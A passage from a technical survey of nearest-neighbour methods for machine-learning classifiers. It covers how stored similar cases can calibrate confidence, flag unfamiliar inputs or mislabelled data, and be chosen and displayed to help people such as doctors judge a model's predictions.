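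Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on three image datasets. Predicting from the neighbours hardly changed accuracy. It scored 99.1% on MNIST's handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for the network itself, 90.9% compared with 90.6% on house numbers, and 93.6% compared with 93.4% on traffic signs. They then tested two of the networks on images unlike their training data.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean credibility (%) | Network's own mean confidence (%) |
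|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 6 | 33 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9 | 31 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 15 | 52 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18 | 33 |

The paper's summary gives credibility as below 10% and the network's confidence as 20% to 50%, but credibility is below 10% only for the handwritten digits.

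The averages also make credibility look better than they should, because confidence and credibility use different scales. The network's confidence was above 80% for almost all ordinary test images, whereas credibility on ordinary house numbers was spread over the whole range. Part of that spread is expected, since the share for a correct label averages about one half when few scores are tied. A fairer test would choose thresholds at which both measures flag the same percentage of ordinary images, then compare how many unfamiliar images each flags.

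Papernot and McDaniel also hoped the method would resist images altered by an attacker to fool the network, but later work found it less resistant than they had hoped.

Because the neighbours determine the label, the full method is a neighbour classifier. A clinic that wants to keep its own classifier's outputs can still use the calibration by computing $p_y$ for the label that classifier outputs. If the classifier had output "mole" in the first example, the screen could show a warning that the neighbours' support for this diagnosis is only 0.1.

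### Handing uncertain cases to the neighbours

The fallback system of Rajani and colleagues goes further than a warning, because the neighbours decide whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. They tested it on sentence pairs with BERT and RoBERTa, language models with 110 and 125 million parameters. Their vote gives closer neighbours more weight. If $d_i$ is the squared Euclidean distance to neighbour $i$, after standardising the hidden states, then

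$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}}, \qquad p_{\text{kNN}}(y) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=y} w_i$$

where the sums run over the k nearest neighbours and the temperature $T$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Suppose the nearest case is a mole with $d = 1$, followed by two melanomas with $d = 2$ and $d = 3$. With $T = 1$, the mole has 67% of the weight and wins. With $T = 10$, it has 37% and the melanomas win.

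Rajani and colleagues chose k, $T$ and the confidence threshold using validation data. They trained on a small sample of SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs; on a version of that sample that includes edited copies of its pairs; and on ANLI, for which people wrote pairs that earlier models got wrong. They used HANS, which tests whether a model relies on words shared by the two sentences, only for validation and testing.

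| Test set | BERT (%) | With fallback (%) | RoBERTa (%) | With fallback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original | 75.7 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| SNLI, with edited pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| ANLI | 47.2 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| HANS | 52.4 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |

The largest gain was 112 more correct answers on 3,200 pairs, for RoBERTa on ANLI. This result used a threshold of 0.96, so the neighbours may have determined the predictions for a large share of that test set, not just a few doubtful pairs. On the original SNLI sample, where the models were more accurate, the fallback changed almost nothing.

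The fallback can also improve accuracy on difficult examples while lowering it on others. On the HANS pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, it raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 24.6% for one type of pair and from 23.3% to 25.4% for another, and left the third type at 30.6%. Accuracy on the whole test set stayed at 52.4%, so the fallback must have made BERT worse at recognising pairs where the first sentence does imply the second.

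Low confidence is a poor trigger for catching confident mistakes, because the neighbours never get a say in them. *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG* (2026) defines a score that covers this case, for language models that look up evidence before they answer. With $w$ for how close the retrieved neighbours are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the neighbours' most common label, the score is

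$$w\,(1-p)$$

If the neighbours are close ($w = 0.9$) and the model gives their label only a 20% probability, the score is 0.72. If the neighbours are far away, the score stays low no matter how small a probability the model gives their label, because distant cases are weak evidence against the model's prediction.

### Correcting the confidence and keeping the answer

A clinic that cannot accept changed diagnoses can let the neighbours adjust only the percentage beside them. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, multiply all of a classifier's scores by the same number $W$ before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A small $W$ makes the probabilities more equal, but the highest score stays the highest. The number depends on the distances $d_i$ to the $K$ nearest training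 examples and on how many of them, $m$, have the predicted label:

$$W = \frac{a}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-d_i/s} + \lambda\left(\frac{m}{K}+b\right)$$

Validation data determine $a$, $s$, $\lambda$ and $b$. If the score for melanoma is 4 higher than the score for mole, melanoma has a probability of 98% before the correction. With $a = \lambda = 0.5$, $s = 1$, $b = 0.1$ and three neighbours at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the correction lowers this probability to 95% if all three neighbours are melanomas ($W$ is about 0.75) and to 84% if only one is ($W$ is about 0.42).

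For a classifier of film reviews, the correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.42 percentage points to 0.95. On restaurant reviews, the same classifier's gap fell from 4.69 points to 1.45.

The neighbours' labels provided information that their distances did not. On the restaurant reviews, including the labels lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 82% to 72%, but in right answers only from 95% to 93%. Still, a confidence of 72% gives users little warning that an answer is wrong.

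Hashimoto and colleagues searched only the last layer, and their results cast some doubt on the need to search every layer. They compared their method with an earlier one that adjusts confidence using distances at every layer. On a test set of sentence pairs, the earlier method took 785 seconds and theirs took 9. Their method also had a slightly smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on both film reviews and sentence pairs, even without the neighbours' labels.

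In one of their experiments, on identifying names in news text, they combined three shortcuts to speed up the search, which then found only 0.02% of the true nearest neighbours. The warning still worked, as the gap between confidence and accuracy rose only from 1.78 points to 2.14, compared with 7.79 with no correction. So when a system uses a single search for both warnings and explanations, a well-calibrated warning is no evidence that the cases on the screen are the nearest.

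One can also check how often the predictor was right about the neighbours. Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues call this the local accuracy in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning* (about 2014). They classified faults in steel plates with a simple model that was right just over 70% of the time. The model gave one fault, which was actually a bump, a 73.4% probability of belonging to the class "other faults", but it had correctly classified only one of the ten most similar past cases.

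Local accuracy can be misleading when it is computed on training data, because neural networks can fit that data almost perfectly. If the skin classifier gets 99.9% of its training photographs right, nearly every new photograph will appear to have reliable neighbours. The clinic would have to compute local accuracy from held-out cases instead. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) uses a related signal for language models. It combines matches to training cases that the model predicted correctly with the distance to the training set and the distance to the decision boundary.

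### Finding wrong labels

When a prediction disagrees with its neighbours, the error may be in the case base. Rajani and colleagues tested this by changing the labels of 10% of their 1,666 SNLI training pairs and training BERT on the result. They then ran BERT on held-out pairs and found the nearest training pair to each. They marked that training pair as suspect if its label differed from BERT's prediction. The check doesn't need the correct labels of the held-out pairs, so a clinic could run it on photographs that nobody has diagnosed.

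Averaged over three runs, 84% of the suspects were mislabelled (the precision), and the suspects included 73% of all the mislabelled pairs (the recall). With about 167 wrong labels, a reviewer would check roughly 145 pairs to find 122 errors.

Rajani and colleagues compared this with a common alternative, which is to review the training examples with the highest loss first. With that method, a reviewer would have had to check about 65% of the training set to find the same share of errors. This is a weak baseline, since checking 65% of the pairs in random order would find about 65% of the errors. BERT may have memorised the wrong labels, which would have lowered the loss on those examples.

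Random changes are also easier to find than real mistakes. A pair with a randomly switched label usually lies among correctly labelled pairs of another class. Real mistakes are often borderline cases, or are repeated across similar pairs, so the neighbours share the wrong label. When Rajani and colleagues applied the check to the real labels in the version of SNLI with edited pairs, it flagged several errors but also some correctly labelled pairs.

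Papernot and McDaniel used credibility to look for errors in test data by searching for images whose neighbours strongly supported a label other than the recorded one. Among the handwritten digits they found a 4 recorded as a 9, and among the house numbers a 5 recorded as a 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a 5 that the writer seemed to have corrected to a 0. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs.

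In the clinic, a second expert should review a suspect label before anyone changes it. If the developers changed every label that differed from the classifier's prediction, they would add the classifier's mistakes to the case base.

### Exposing false cues

Examining the neighbours of a misclassified input exposed BERT's reliance on colour words, and the method also works for images. Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. A well-known image network classified the photograph as "basketball", and another group had presented it as evidence of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air near the top of the picture.

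When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket". All the nearest images in that class showed white tennis players, often dressed in white and on a green lawn, as Obama was in the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, but that this did not rule out an effect of skin colour. The neighbours suggested several possible cues (the ball, the clothes, the raised arms, the background), but cropping the image tested only the ball.

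Searching for cues by eye is slow. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) partly automated the search in text by removing one word at a time and measuring how much the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. A large fall means that the word was keeping the text close to cases with that label. On SNLI, "nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction pair that contained it. People writing contradictions for that dataset tend to use negations, so the word often reveals the label.

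In film reviews averaging 20 words, this method highlighted 3.7 words, compared with 5.8 for a method that measures the fall in the network's own confidence. It also handled "terribly" better in phrases such as "terribly impressive". The confidence method nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word in a positive sentence. But if a review expresses the same opinion in four ways, removing one of them barely changes the neighbours, and the method may find no important words.

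### Inputs unlike any stored case

Credibility can be high even when an input is far from its nearest neighbours, because the disagreement score counts their labels and ignores their distances. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a carpet to the skin classifier. The photograph's nearest neighbours may be far away at every layer, but if all of them are moles, the disagreement score for "mole" is 0 and credibility is 1. Catching such inputs requires a limit on how far away the neighbours can be.

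*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a common way to set a distance limit. Developers scale every stored hidden state to length 1 and measure the distance from each to its k-th nearest neighbour. To flag 5% of familiar inputs, they set the limit so that 95% of these distances fall below it. With the clinic's 16,691 cases, about 835 would lie above the limit. A new photograph triggers a warning if its k-th nearest neighbour is farther away than the limit. The developers should check the limit on held-out photographs, since the network may group its training data more tightly than new images.

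Even a well-chosen limit fails when the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs similar hidden states. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then tested whether distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. Distance achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. The network could learn to tell cats from vehicles without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. The test measured distance from each class's average, not from individual neighbours, but neighbour distance can't separate overlapping hidden states either.

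The same paper shows that the problem also affects larger networks. In four networks trained on ImageNet, even a linear classifier fitted directly to the hidden states of familiar and unfamiliar images could not clearly separate the most difficult ones. A real warning system would not have the unfamiliar images to learn from. In a clinical model, images of a rare skin disease could lie among those of harmless moles for the same reason that the dogs lay among the cats.

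Tests on other data show partial success. Hashimoto and colleagues tried using corrected confidence to tell restaurant reviews from film reviews. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.63 to 0.71, but with the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind correctly, the method still misclassified about 74% of the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) did better on handwritten digits. With a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5, the area under the curve for detecting the digits 6 to 9 was 0.89, and the corresponding error was 44%.

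In one example from that paper, the network classified an unfamiliar 8 as a 3. The nearest stored 3s did not look much like the 8, and the nearest 2s were closer to it in the hidden states. A user who sees both groups can understand why the system raised a warning.

A separate, general-purpose encoder may detect unfamiliar inputs better than the predictor does. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning for a task broke up the clusters that a general language model forms, so that unfamiliar texts could end up in the gaps. The clinic could therefore look for similar cases in the classifier's hidden states, and check a general image network's hidden states for signs that a picture is unfamiliar.

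### Warnings for language models

Many of these methods assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels. A language model that writes free text has no such list, and *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that detectors for it need a different design. One solution is to check only the request. Ganguly and colleagues collected about 40,000 harmless prompts and used three separate sentence encoders to compare new prompts with their nearest neighbours among them. They flagged prompts that did not fit in with the harmless ones as possible threats, and needed no harmful examples for training.

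On one collection of offensive posts, the system caught 95% of them while flagging 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. But the offensive texts came from social media, while the harmless ones were instructions to AI assistants. The system could have done well by recognising the style of a social media post, in which case it might flag a friendly post too. Ganguly and colleagues do, however, report 75% fewer wrongly blocked requests than traditional methods on a set of harmless prompts designed to test for such mistakes.

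Other methods examine the answer. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, look for answers that have drifted away from the text they are supposed to rely on. They pool the hidden states of the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens, and count the prompt tokens whose nearest neighbour is also in the prompt. If the two groups were thoroughly mixed, with $n_1$ prompt tokens among $n$ in total, the expected count would be

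$$\frac{n_1(n_1-1)}{n-1}$$

For 100 prompt tokens and 20 answer tokens, this is about 83. A count of 97 would mean that the answer's hidden states lie mostly apart from the prompt's, which may indicate that the model made something up.

The area under the ROC curve for detecting invented content ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.78, depending on the dataset and on which of two older 7-billion-parameter models wrote the answers. The method also stores no past cases, so it can't show a user similar cases alongside a warning. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far the tokens of a new answer lie from those of earlier good answers, but it summarises the good answers as a distribution instead of searching for neighbours.

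Held-out data can turn any uncertainty score into a rule for when a model should decline to answer. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score for each question in a set with known answers and use one of these scores as the limit. The model says it doesn't know whenever a new question's score is above the limit. With 99 questions in the set and a target of answering at least 80% of new ones, the limit is the 80th smallest score.

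They also derive a lower bound on the share of given answers that are correct. In their tests on six datasets, that share averaged 75%. Their score uses no neighbours, but the distance to the k-th neighbour could replace it. The guarantees hold only if shuffling the new questions together with the calibration questions would make no statistical difference. A hospital that calibrates its warnings on last year's patients loses the guarantee when it buys a new camera or starts treating a different group of people. It would then need to recalibrate on recent cases.

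## Choosing which cases to show and how to show them

The search can rank all 16,691 skin photographs by their distance from a new one, but a doctor will look at only a few. Showing the nearest few is often a poor choice. They may be almost identical, so that the fifth adds nothing to the first. They may all have the same diagnosis, which leaves the doctor no cases with a different diagnosis to compare them with. And because the distance is measured in the predictor's hidden states, the doctor may not see how they resemble the new photograph.

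Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues pointed out in *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004) that the nearest neighbour may be the wrong case to show, even when the model bases its prediction on neighbours. They proposed choosing cases by "explanation utility", a score that can differ from the similarity score used to find neighbours.

### Which classes to show

Searching for similar cases only within the predicted class can make almost any prediction look plausible. If the classifier labels a harmless mole "melanoma", the doctor sees the melanomas that most resemble it but no harmless moles.

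Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested such a display on photographs of 200 bird species. Their classifier labelled each photograph by a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs and was right 85.5% of the time. They drew 300 photographs it had labelled correctly and 300 it had labelled wrongly. Fifty-nine people each saw 30 of these and decided whether the label was right. With each photograph, they were shown the predicted species, the classifier's confidence and up to five neighbours of that species.

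The participants accepted 81.5% of all labels, right and wrong combined. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly quotes this figure as the share of wrong labels accepted. That share was about 67%, since the participants rejected 33.2% of the wrong labels. Their overall accuracy was 64.75%, which implies that they accepted roughly 96% of the right labels. The most common mistake, made 21 times, was accepting the label "western gull" for a California gull.

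*PCNN* proposes using the same five places on the screen for five different classes.

1. The classifier ranks the species by probability.
2. For each of the five likeliest species, the search finds the training photograph of that species whose hidden state is nearest to the new one.
3. The screen shows these five photographs with the predicted label.

The original bird classifier's top prediction was right for 85.9% of photographs, and the right species was among its top five for 97.5%. Showing pictures of the top five species would therefore include the right one for about four in five of the classifier's errors. Showing only the top two would include it for about half of the errors, and the top three for about two thirds.

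Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested the display with 60 volunteers from their institution, 33 of whom saw five pictures of the predicted species, while 27 saw one picture from each of the five likeliest species. Each volunteer judged 30 labels. Accuracy was 54.55% with one species and 64.58% with several. The gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance differences between participants are unlikely to explain it. But 53% of the labels in the one-species group were wrong, compared with 50% in the other. With equal shares of wrong labels, the gap would have been about 8 points instead of 10.

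The extra pictures made people more sceptical of right labels as well as wrong ones. People who saw several species rejected 49.31% of the wrong labels, compared with 22.28% for those who saw one. But they also accepted fewer of the right labels, 79.78% compared with 90.99% for those who saw one.

This scepticism helped in the study because about half of the labels were wrong. In ordinary use, the classifier would be wrong only 11.4% of the time. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 ordinary predictions.

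| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 806 | 707 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 25 | 56 |
| Correct decisions | 831 | 763 |

The gain becomes a loss of nearly 7 points, and accepting every label would give 886 correct decisions, more than either group made. These figures are only a rough guide, because people who knew that errors were rare might judge differently. At the study's rates, the several-species display produces more correct decisions only when more than about 29% of the predictions are wrong.

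Showing several species prevents 31 wrong acceptances but causes 99 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile if accepting a wrong label does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is probably true when the classifier outputs "harmless mole", because a wrong acceptance could leave a cancer untreated, while a wrong rejection may only mean a second examination.

A clinic could also show cases from several classes only when a prediction is doubtful, since errors are more common then. In *KLEOR*, Cummins and Bridge (2006) suggested something similar for neighbour classifiers, where the system could show cases for each competing outcome when the vote is close. Neither they nor Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested a display that changes in this way. As classifiers improve, showing several classes only for doubtful predictions becomes more attractive than showing them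 every time.

Comparing the input with pictures from several classes can also improve the prediction. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species. They multiplied the classifier's probability for each of the ten most likely species by this network's score for the nearest photograph of that species. For one photograph of a lazuli bunting, the classifier gave indigo bunting 57%, blue grosbeak 24% and lazuli bunting 16%. The comparison scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98, so the products were 0, 0.09 and 0.16, and the correct species ranked first. Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 85.83% to 88.59%. A clinic that cannot change its classifier's outputs could instead use a low comparison score as a warning.

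### Cases nearer the decision boundary

The most convincing case from a class is often one that was less likely to belong to it. In an example from Cummins and Bridge, a system predicts that a man who has drunk 10 units of alcohol is over the legal limit, and three stored cases match him in weight, meal and drinking time.

| Stored case | Units drunk | Difference from new case | Breath test |
|---|---|---|---|
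| A | 11 | 1 | Over the limit |
| B | 8 | 2 | Over the limit |
| C | 6 | 4 | Under the limit |

Case A is the nearest, but it gives weak support because the man drank more than the new person, so his being over the limit doesn't show that 10 units is enough. Case B gives much stronger support, because if 8 units put a similar man over the limit, 10 units should too. Case B lies between the new case and the decision boundary, the point where the prediction changes, which is somewhere between 6 and 8 units here. To support the opposite prediction, "under the limit", the system would look for someone who drank more than the new person and was still under.

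A case like B is called a semi-factual because it supports an "even if" statement. The man would be over the limit even if he had drunk only 8 units. Keane and colleagues say a good semi-factual shows how far a feature can change without changing the outcome. In their example, a farmer learns that the yield would stay the same even with twice the fertiliser.

Doyle and colleagues found such cases by taking a set of nearest neighbours and re-ranking them. *Even if Explanations* (2023) gives their score as

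$$U(q,x,c) = \sum_f w_f\,\xi(q_f,x_f,c)$$

where $q$ is the new case, $x$ a stored one, $c$ the predicted class and $w_f$ the importance of feature $f$. The function $\xi$ measures how convincing the difference in that feature is. For "over the limit", it is high if the stored person drank less than the new one, but it falls again if he drank far less, since cases close to the boundary may be outliers. An expert has to specify this function for each feature and each class, which makes ten functions for five features and two classes.

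Cummins and Bridge replaced the expert's functions with ordinary distances. Their simplest method finds the case of the other class nearest to the new case (C in the table), then the case of the predicted class nearest to C (B). A stricter version also requires B to be closer to the new case than C is. Without this requirement, the search could return an over-the-limit case from a quite different group of people.

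Cummins and Bridge tested the methods with 30 staff and students, using data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs. Each person saw correct predictions, each with two cases, and chose the more convincing case. The simplest method beat the expert-designed score by 27 choices to 2, with one tie. However, the nearest neighbour was never one of the options. To compare against it, they cite earlier work by Doyle and colleagues, in which one expert preferred the boundary-side case to the nearest neighbour for eight of nine predictions. The exception was a prediction where the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case.

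These tests measured how convincing a case was when the prediction was right. A method that finds more convincing cases for right predictions may also do so for wrong ones, which these comparisons didn't test. Cummins and Bridge also warn that cases near the boundary are more likely to be mislabeled and that a convincing case can hide a prediction's uncertainty. The skin collection includes diagnoses based only on an expert's opinion, so its boundary cases would need extra checking.

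The distance-based methods would also work on hidden states, but the argument for them is weaker there. More alcohol always makes "over the limit" more likely, and anyone can see that 8 is less than 10. Suppose instead that the skin classifier gives a new lesion a 90% probability of melanoma, and the search finds a confirmed melanoma that it had scored at 65%. The old case shows only that a lower score was right at least once, which doesn't mean the new lesion is a melanoma too. The doctor also may not see what made the old lesion less typical. She would learn more from the share of held-out lesions with scores near 90% that turned out to be melanomas.

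Even with named measurements, a boundary-side case can confuse people. If the stored drinker drank fewer units but also ate a smaller meal, the two differences have opposite effects on the prediction. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, note that users may lack the knowledge needed to see why a case is relevant. One framework they examine therefore fits a logistic regression around the new case to explain the effect of each difference. The screen could then show that the smaller meal made "over the limit" more likely and drinking fewer units made it less likely. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, had already used local estimates of each feature's importance to select cases from an opaque model's own data.

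### Whose idea of similarity to use

Two photographs that are close in the predictor's hidden states may look quite different to a person. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, tried to solve this by training a network on human judgements of similarity as well as on labels. They showed people a reference picture with two others and asked which of the two looked more like it. They collected 4,000 answers about butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays. Training then minimised

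$$\lambda\,L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\lambda)\sum \max\big(d(r,p)-d(r,n)+1,\;0\big)$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual loss for wrong labels, $d$ is the Euclidean distance between hidden states, $r$ is the reference picture, $p$ the picture people chose and $n$ the one they didn't. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5. If $p$ is at a distance of 2 from the reference and $n$ at 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It disappears once $p$ is closer than $n$ by at least 1.

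Liu and colleagues then asked new participants, 30 for each way of choosing cases, to classify pictures. The participants saw one training picture from each of the two classes but not the network's prediction. The researchers call this neutral decision support because the display doesn't favour either answer. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| How the two training pictures were chosen | Butterflies and moths (%) | Chest X-rays (%) |
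|---|---|---|
| Nearest in an ordinary classifier's hidden states | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| At random from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Nearest in hidden states also trained on human judgements | 95.3 | 79.1 |

The ordinary classifiers were right about 97% of the time on both tasks, so their hidden states clearly separated the classes. Yet for butterflies and moths, the neighbours found using those hidden states were worse than random pictures. An accurate classifier can therefore be a bad source of comparisons. The butterfly test had only about 40 test images, and the people who judged the X-rays had no medical training, so we can't conclude much about doctors from either result.

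The improvement may be much smaller on a screen that shows only pictures from the predicted class. Liu and colleagues also showed people each network's nearest picture from the same class and asked which looked more like the new picture. People chose the one from the network trained on human judgements only 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths. For X-rays the figure was 51.6%, which is indistinguishable from chance. So much of the gain in the main test probably came from choosing a better picture from the other class.

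Training on human judgements changes the predictor, which a clinic with a tested classifier may not accept. The clinic could instead train a separate network on human judgements and use it to search for similar cases. Liu and colleagues warn that this might mislead or deceive people, because the cases would come from a different model than the prediction: "it becomes persuasion rather than justification". The objection is weaker if the clinic presents the pictures only as patients with similar-looking skin and makes no claim about the classifier.

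Liu and colleagues also tested a display meant to persuade, which pairs the nearest case of the predicted class with the farthest case of the other class. With the human-trained hidden states, people's accuracy rose to 97.8% for butterflies and moths and 90.0% for X-rays. The classifiers were nearly always right, so pushing people towards the prediction improved their scores. Liu and colleagues advise against using this display in practice because it pushes people just as hard when the prediction is wrong.

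### What to mark in the pictures

A box drawn around part of each picture can show the doctor where to look. If the classifier had relied on rulers, the doctor would notice it much faster with a box around the ruler than with three unmarked photographs.

In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) developed a way to add such boxes to an existing image classifier. Their method uses the grid of hidden states that the network computes before averaging them into one list.

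1. It estimates how much each position in the grid contributes to the predicted class and marks the most important one in the new picture.
2. It takes the 50 nearest training pictures and looks for the position whose hidden state is closest to the marked one.
3. It considers only positions with more than a fifth of the highest importance in their own picture, so that the matching box also covers something the classifier uses.

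A related version of the method, which divides pictures into irregular patches, explained why a network had classified a zebra as a fence. The method linked the blue background and the grass to training pictures of fences. But one box seldom contains everything that affects the classification. In tests on ImageNet, hiding the marked region had little effect on the network's score, perhaps because the network also used other objects in the picture.

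Kenny and colleagues tested the boxes with 163 people. Each person rated, from 1 to 5, how correct the classifier's labels were for 24 misclassified pictures and 8 correctly classified ones. Half of the misclassified pictures had boxes. For clear errors, the boxes made no difference (average ratings of 1.37 and 1.38). For four ambiguous errors in one of the two sets of pictures, the average rating rose from 2.83 without boxes to 3.04 with them.

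One of the ambiguous errors was a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had classified as "lemon". Kenny and colleagues argue that the higher rating is reasonable, since the box shows that the network based its label on a real lemon. But the boxes made a wrong label seem less wrong. The result is also fragile, because the researchers selected the ambiguous pictures after seeing the ratings and used a one-tailed test (p = 0.036). A two-tailed test would not have reached the usual threshold. Because all the correctly classified pictures were attention checks, the study cannot show whether boxes help people tell right labels from wrong ones.

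Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen included both right and wrong labels. They divided each picture into 49 patches and re-ranked the 50 nearest training pictures by how well five pairs of patches matched. The top 20 pictures then voted on the label. Some participants saw neighbours with the matched patches marked. These patches had helped to determine the prediction, unlike boxes added afterwards. Other participants saw the same kind of neighbours without the marks. The table gives average accuracy for two ways of matching patches, with 57 to 60 people in each group.

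| | Without marks (%) | With marks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first method | 77.72 | 78.87 |
| ImageNet, second method | 77.56 | 77.23 |
| Birds, first method | 64.12 | 67.64 |
| Birds, second method | 65.72 | 69.72 |

The marks had no measurable effect on ImageNet, but both improvements on birds were statistically significant. Marks may help more with birds because two species can differ only in small details, while most people can tell a bee from a teapot without help. Marks also made people more sceptical. With the second method, they accepted 66% of the bird labels instead of 77%. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest that people lost confidence when some of the marked patches showed only background. Half of the labels were wrong here too, so part of the benefit could disappear in ordinary use if fewer labels are wrong.

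For cases made up of measurements, a system can mark the features that bring a neighbour close. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, do this by comparing neighbours from opposite classes. If $x$ is the new case, $u$ a neighbour from the winning class and $v$ one from the other class, the evidence for the winning class is the difference between the squared distances, which splits into one term per feature:

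$$\sum_f \left[(x_f-v_f)^2-(x_f-u_f)^2\right]$$

Suppose a lesion has an asymmetry score of 5 and a diameter of 6 millimetres. A melanoma in the case base has values of 5 and 8, and a mole has 1 and 6. Each feature contributes its squared difference from the mole minus its squared difference from the melanoma, which is 16 − 0 = 16 for asymmetry and 0 − 4 = −4 for diameter. The lesion is closer to the melanoma because of its asymmetry, even though its diameter matches the mole's. The full method averages over several such pairs and slightly adjusts the terms.

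To test their explanations of neighbour votes, Bley and colleagues removed features in order of importance and checked how soon the vote changed. Their method beat two common alternatives on 9 of 11 datasets and took about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. But they applied it to the original measurements and pixels, not to a predictor's hidden states, whose entries mean little to a doctor. They also did not test whether the explanations helped users.

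### How many cases to show, and with what information

Showing five cases is common, but mostly by convention. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen showed at most five of their classifier's 20 voting neighbours because earlier studies had found displays of that size useful, and other research had found displays of ten or more images hard to interpret. They chose the number of marked patches in preliminary tests, where three patches gave people too little information and nine or more cluttered the pictures. None of these studies measured whether people decide better with three pictures or five.

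Showing fewer cases than voted makes the explanation incomplete, but a count can restore part of what is missing. A doctor who reads "12 of the 20 nearest cases were melanomas" learns in one line that eight were not. The cases shown should also be varied. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen found that plain nearest neighbours were less varied than those chosen by matching patches, and they suspect that this lack of variety is one reason people accepted so many wrong labels. A simple way to add variety would be to show no more than one photograph per patient.

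A single case can also contain too much information. Cummins and Bridge saw an expert struggle to compare cases with 14 attributes each. Hiding the less important attributes would make the comparison easier, but users might suspect that the system was withholding something. The screen could show the important attributes first and let the doctor open the rest.

Each picture needs its confirmed diagnosis and how it was confirmed, since a pathology result is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. The classifier's output for the stored case, shown separately, can reveal a past error. If the screen shows "confirmed: harmless mole; classifier's output: melanoma", the doctor learns that the classifier mistook a similar lesion for melanoma. As with local accuracy, these outputs should come from cases the classifier did not train on. Showing past errors seems likely to help people reject wrong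 predictions, but none of the user studies above tested this.

A doctor can't interpret a raw distance such as 14.2. She could more easily understand a comparison with held-out photographs, for example that nine in ten of them had a closer nearest neighbour than this photograph does. That would warn her that even the best match is poor.

Distance between hidden states is a poor way to choose among several likely classes. When Nguyen, Chen and colleagues re-ranked the most likely bird species using only the cosine similarity between hidden states, accuracy was 60.2%, far below the classifier's 85.8%. Showing one picture per class with its distance would therefore often make a wrong class look like the best match.

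## Measuring the effect of similar cases on trust

Once the clinic has decided which cases to show, it needs to find out how they affect the doctors. The easiest way is to ask the doctors how much they trust the classifier with and without the cases. But their answers can be misleading, because a doctor may trust the classifier more and still make as many mistakes as before, or more.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched 729 results for experiments that measured how people respond to right and wrong advice from an AI system, and kept 22, mostly from 2023 to 2025. They treat trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or rejecting advice. It is appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice,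 which requires telling the two apart. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

A doctor's trust in a classifier can be higher or lower than her reliance on it. She may accept a diagnosis from a classifier she distrusts because she has no time to check it. Another doctor may trust the classifier because it usually agrees with her, but that trust doesn't show how she acts when the classifier is wrong. A questionnaire also gives one trust score for a whole session, while reliance can change from one patient to the next.

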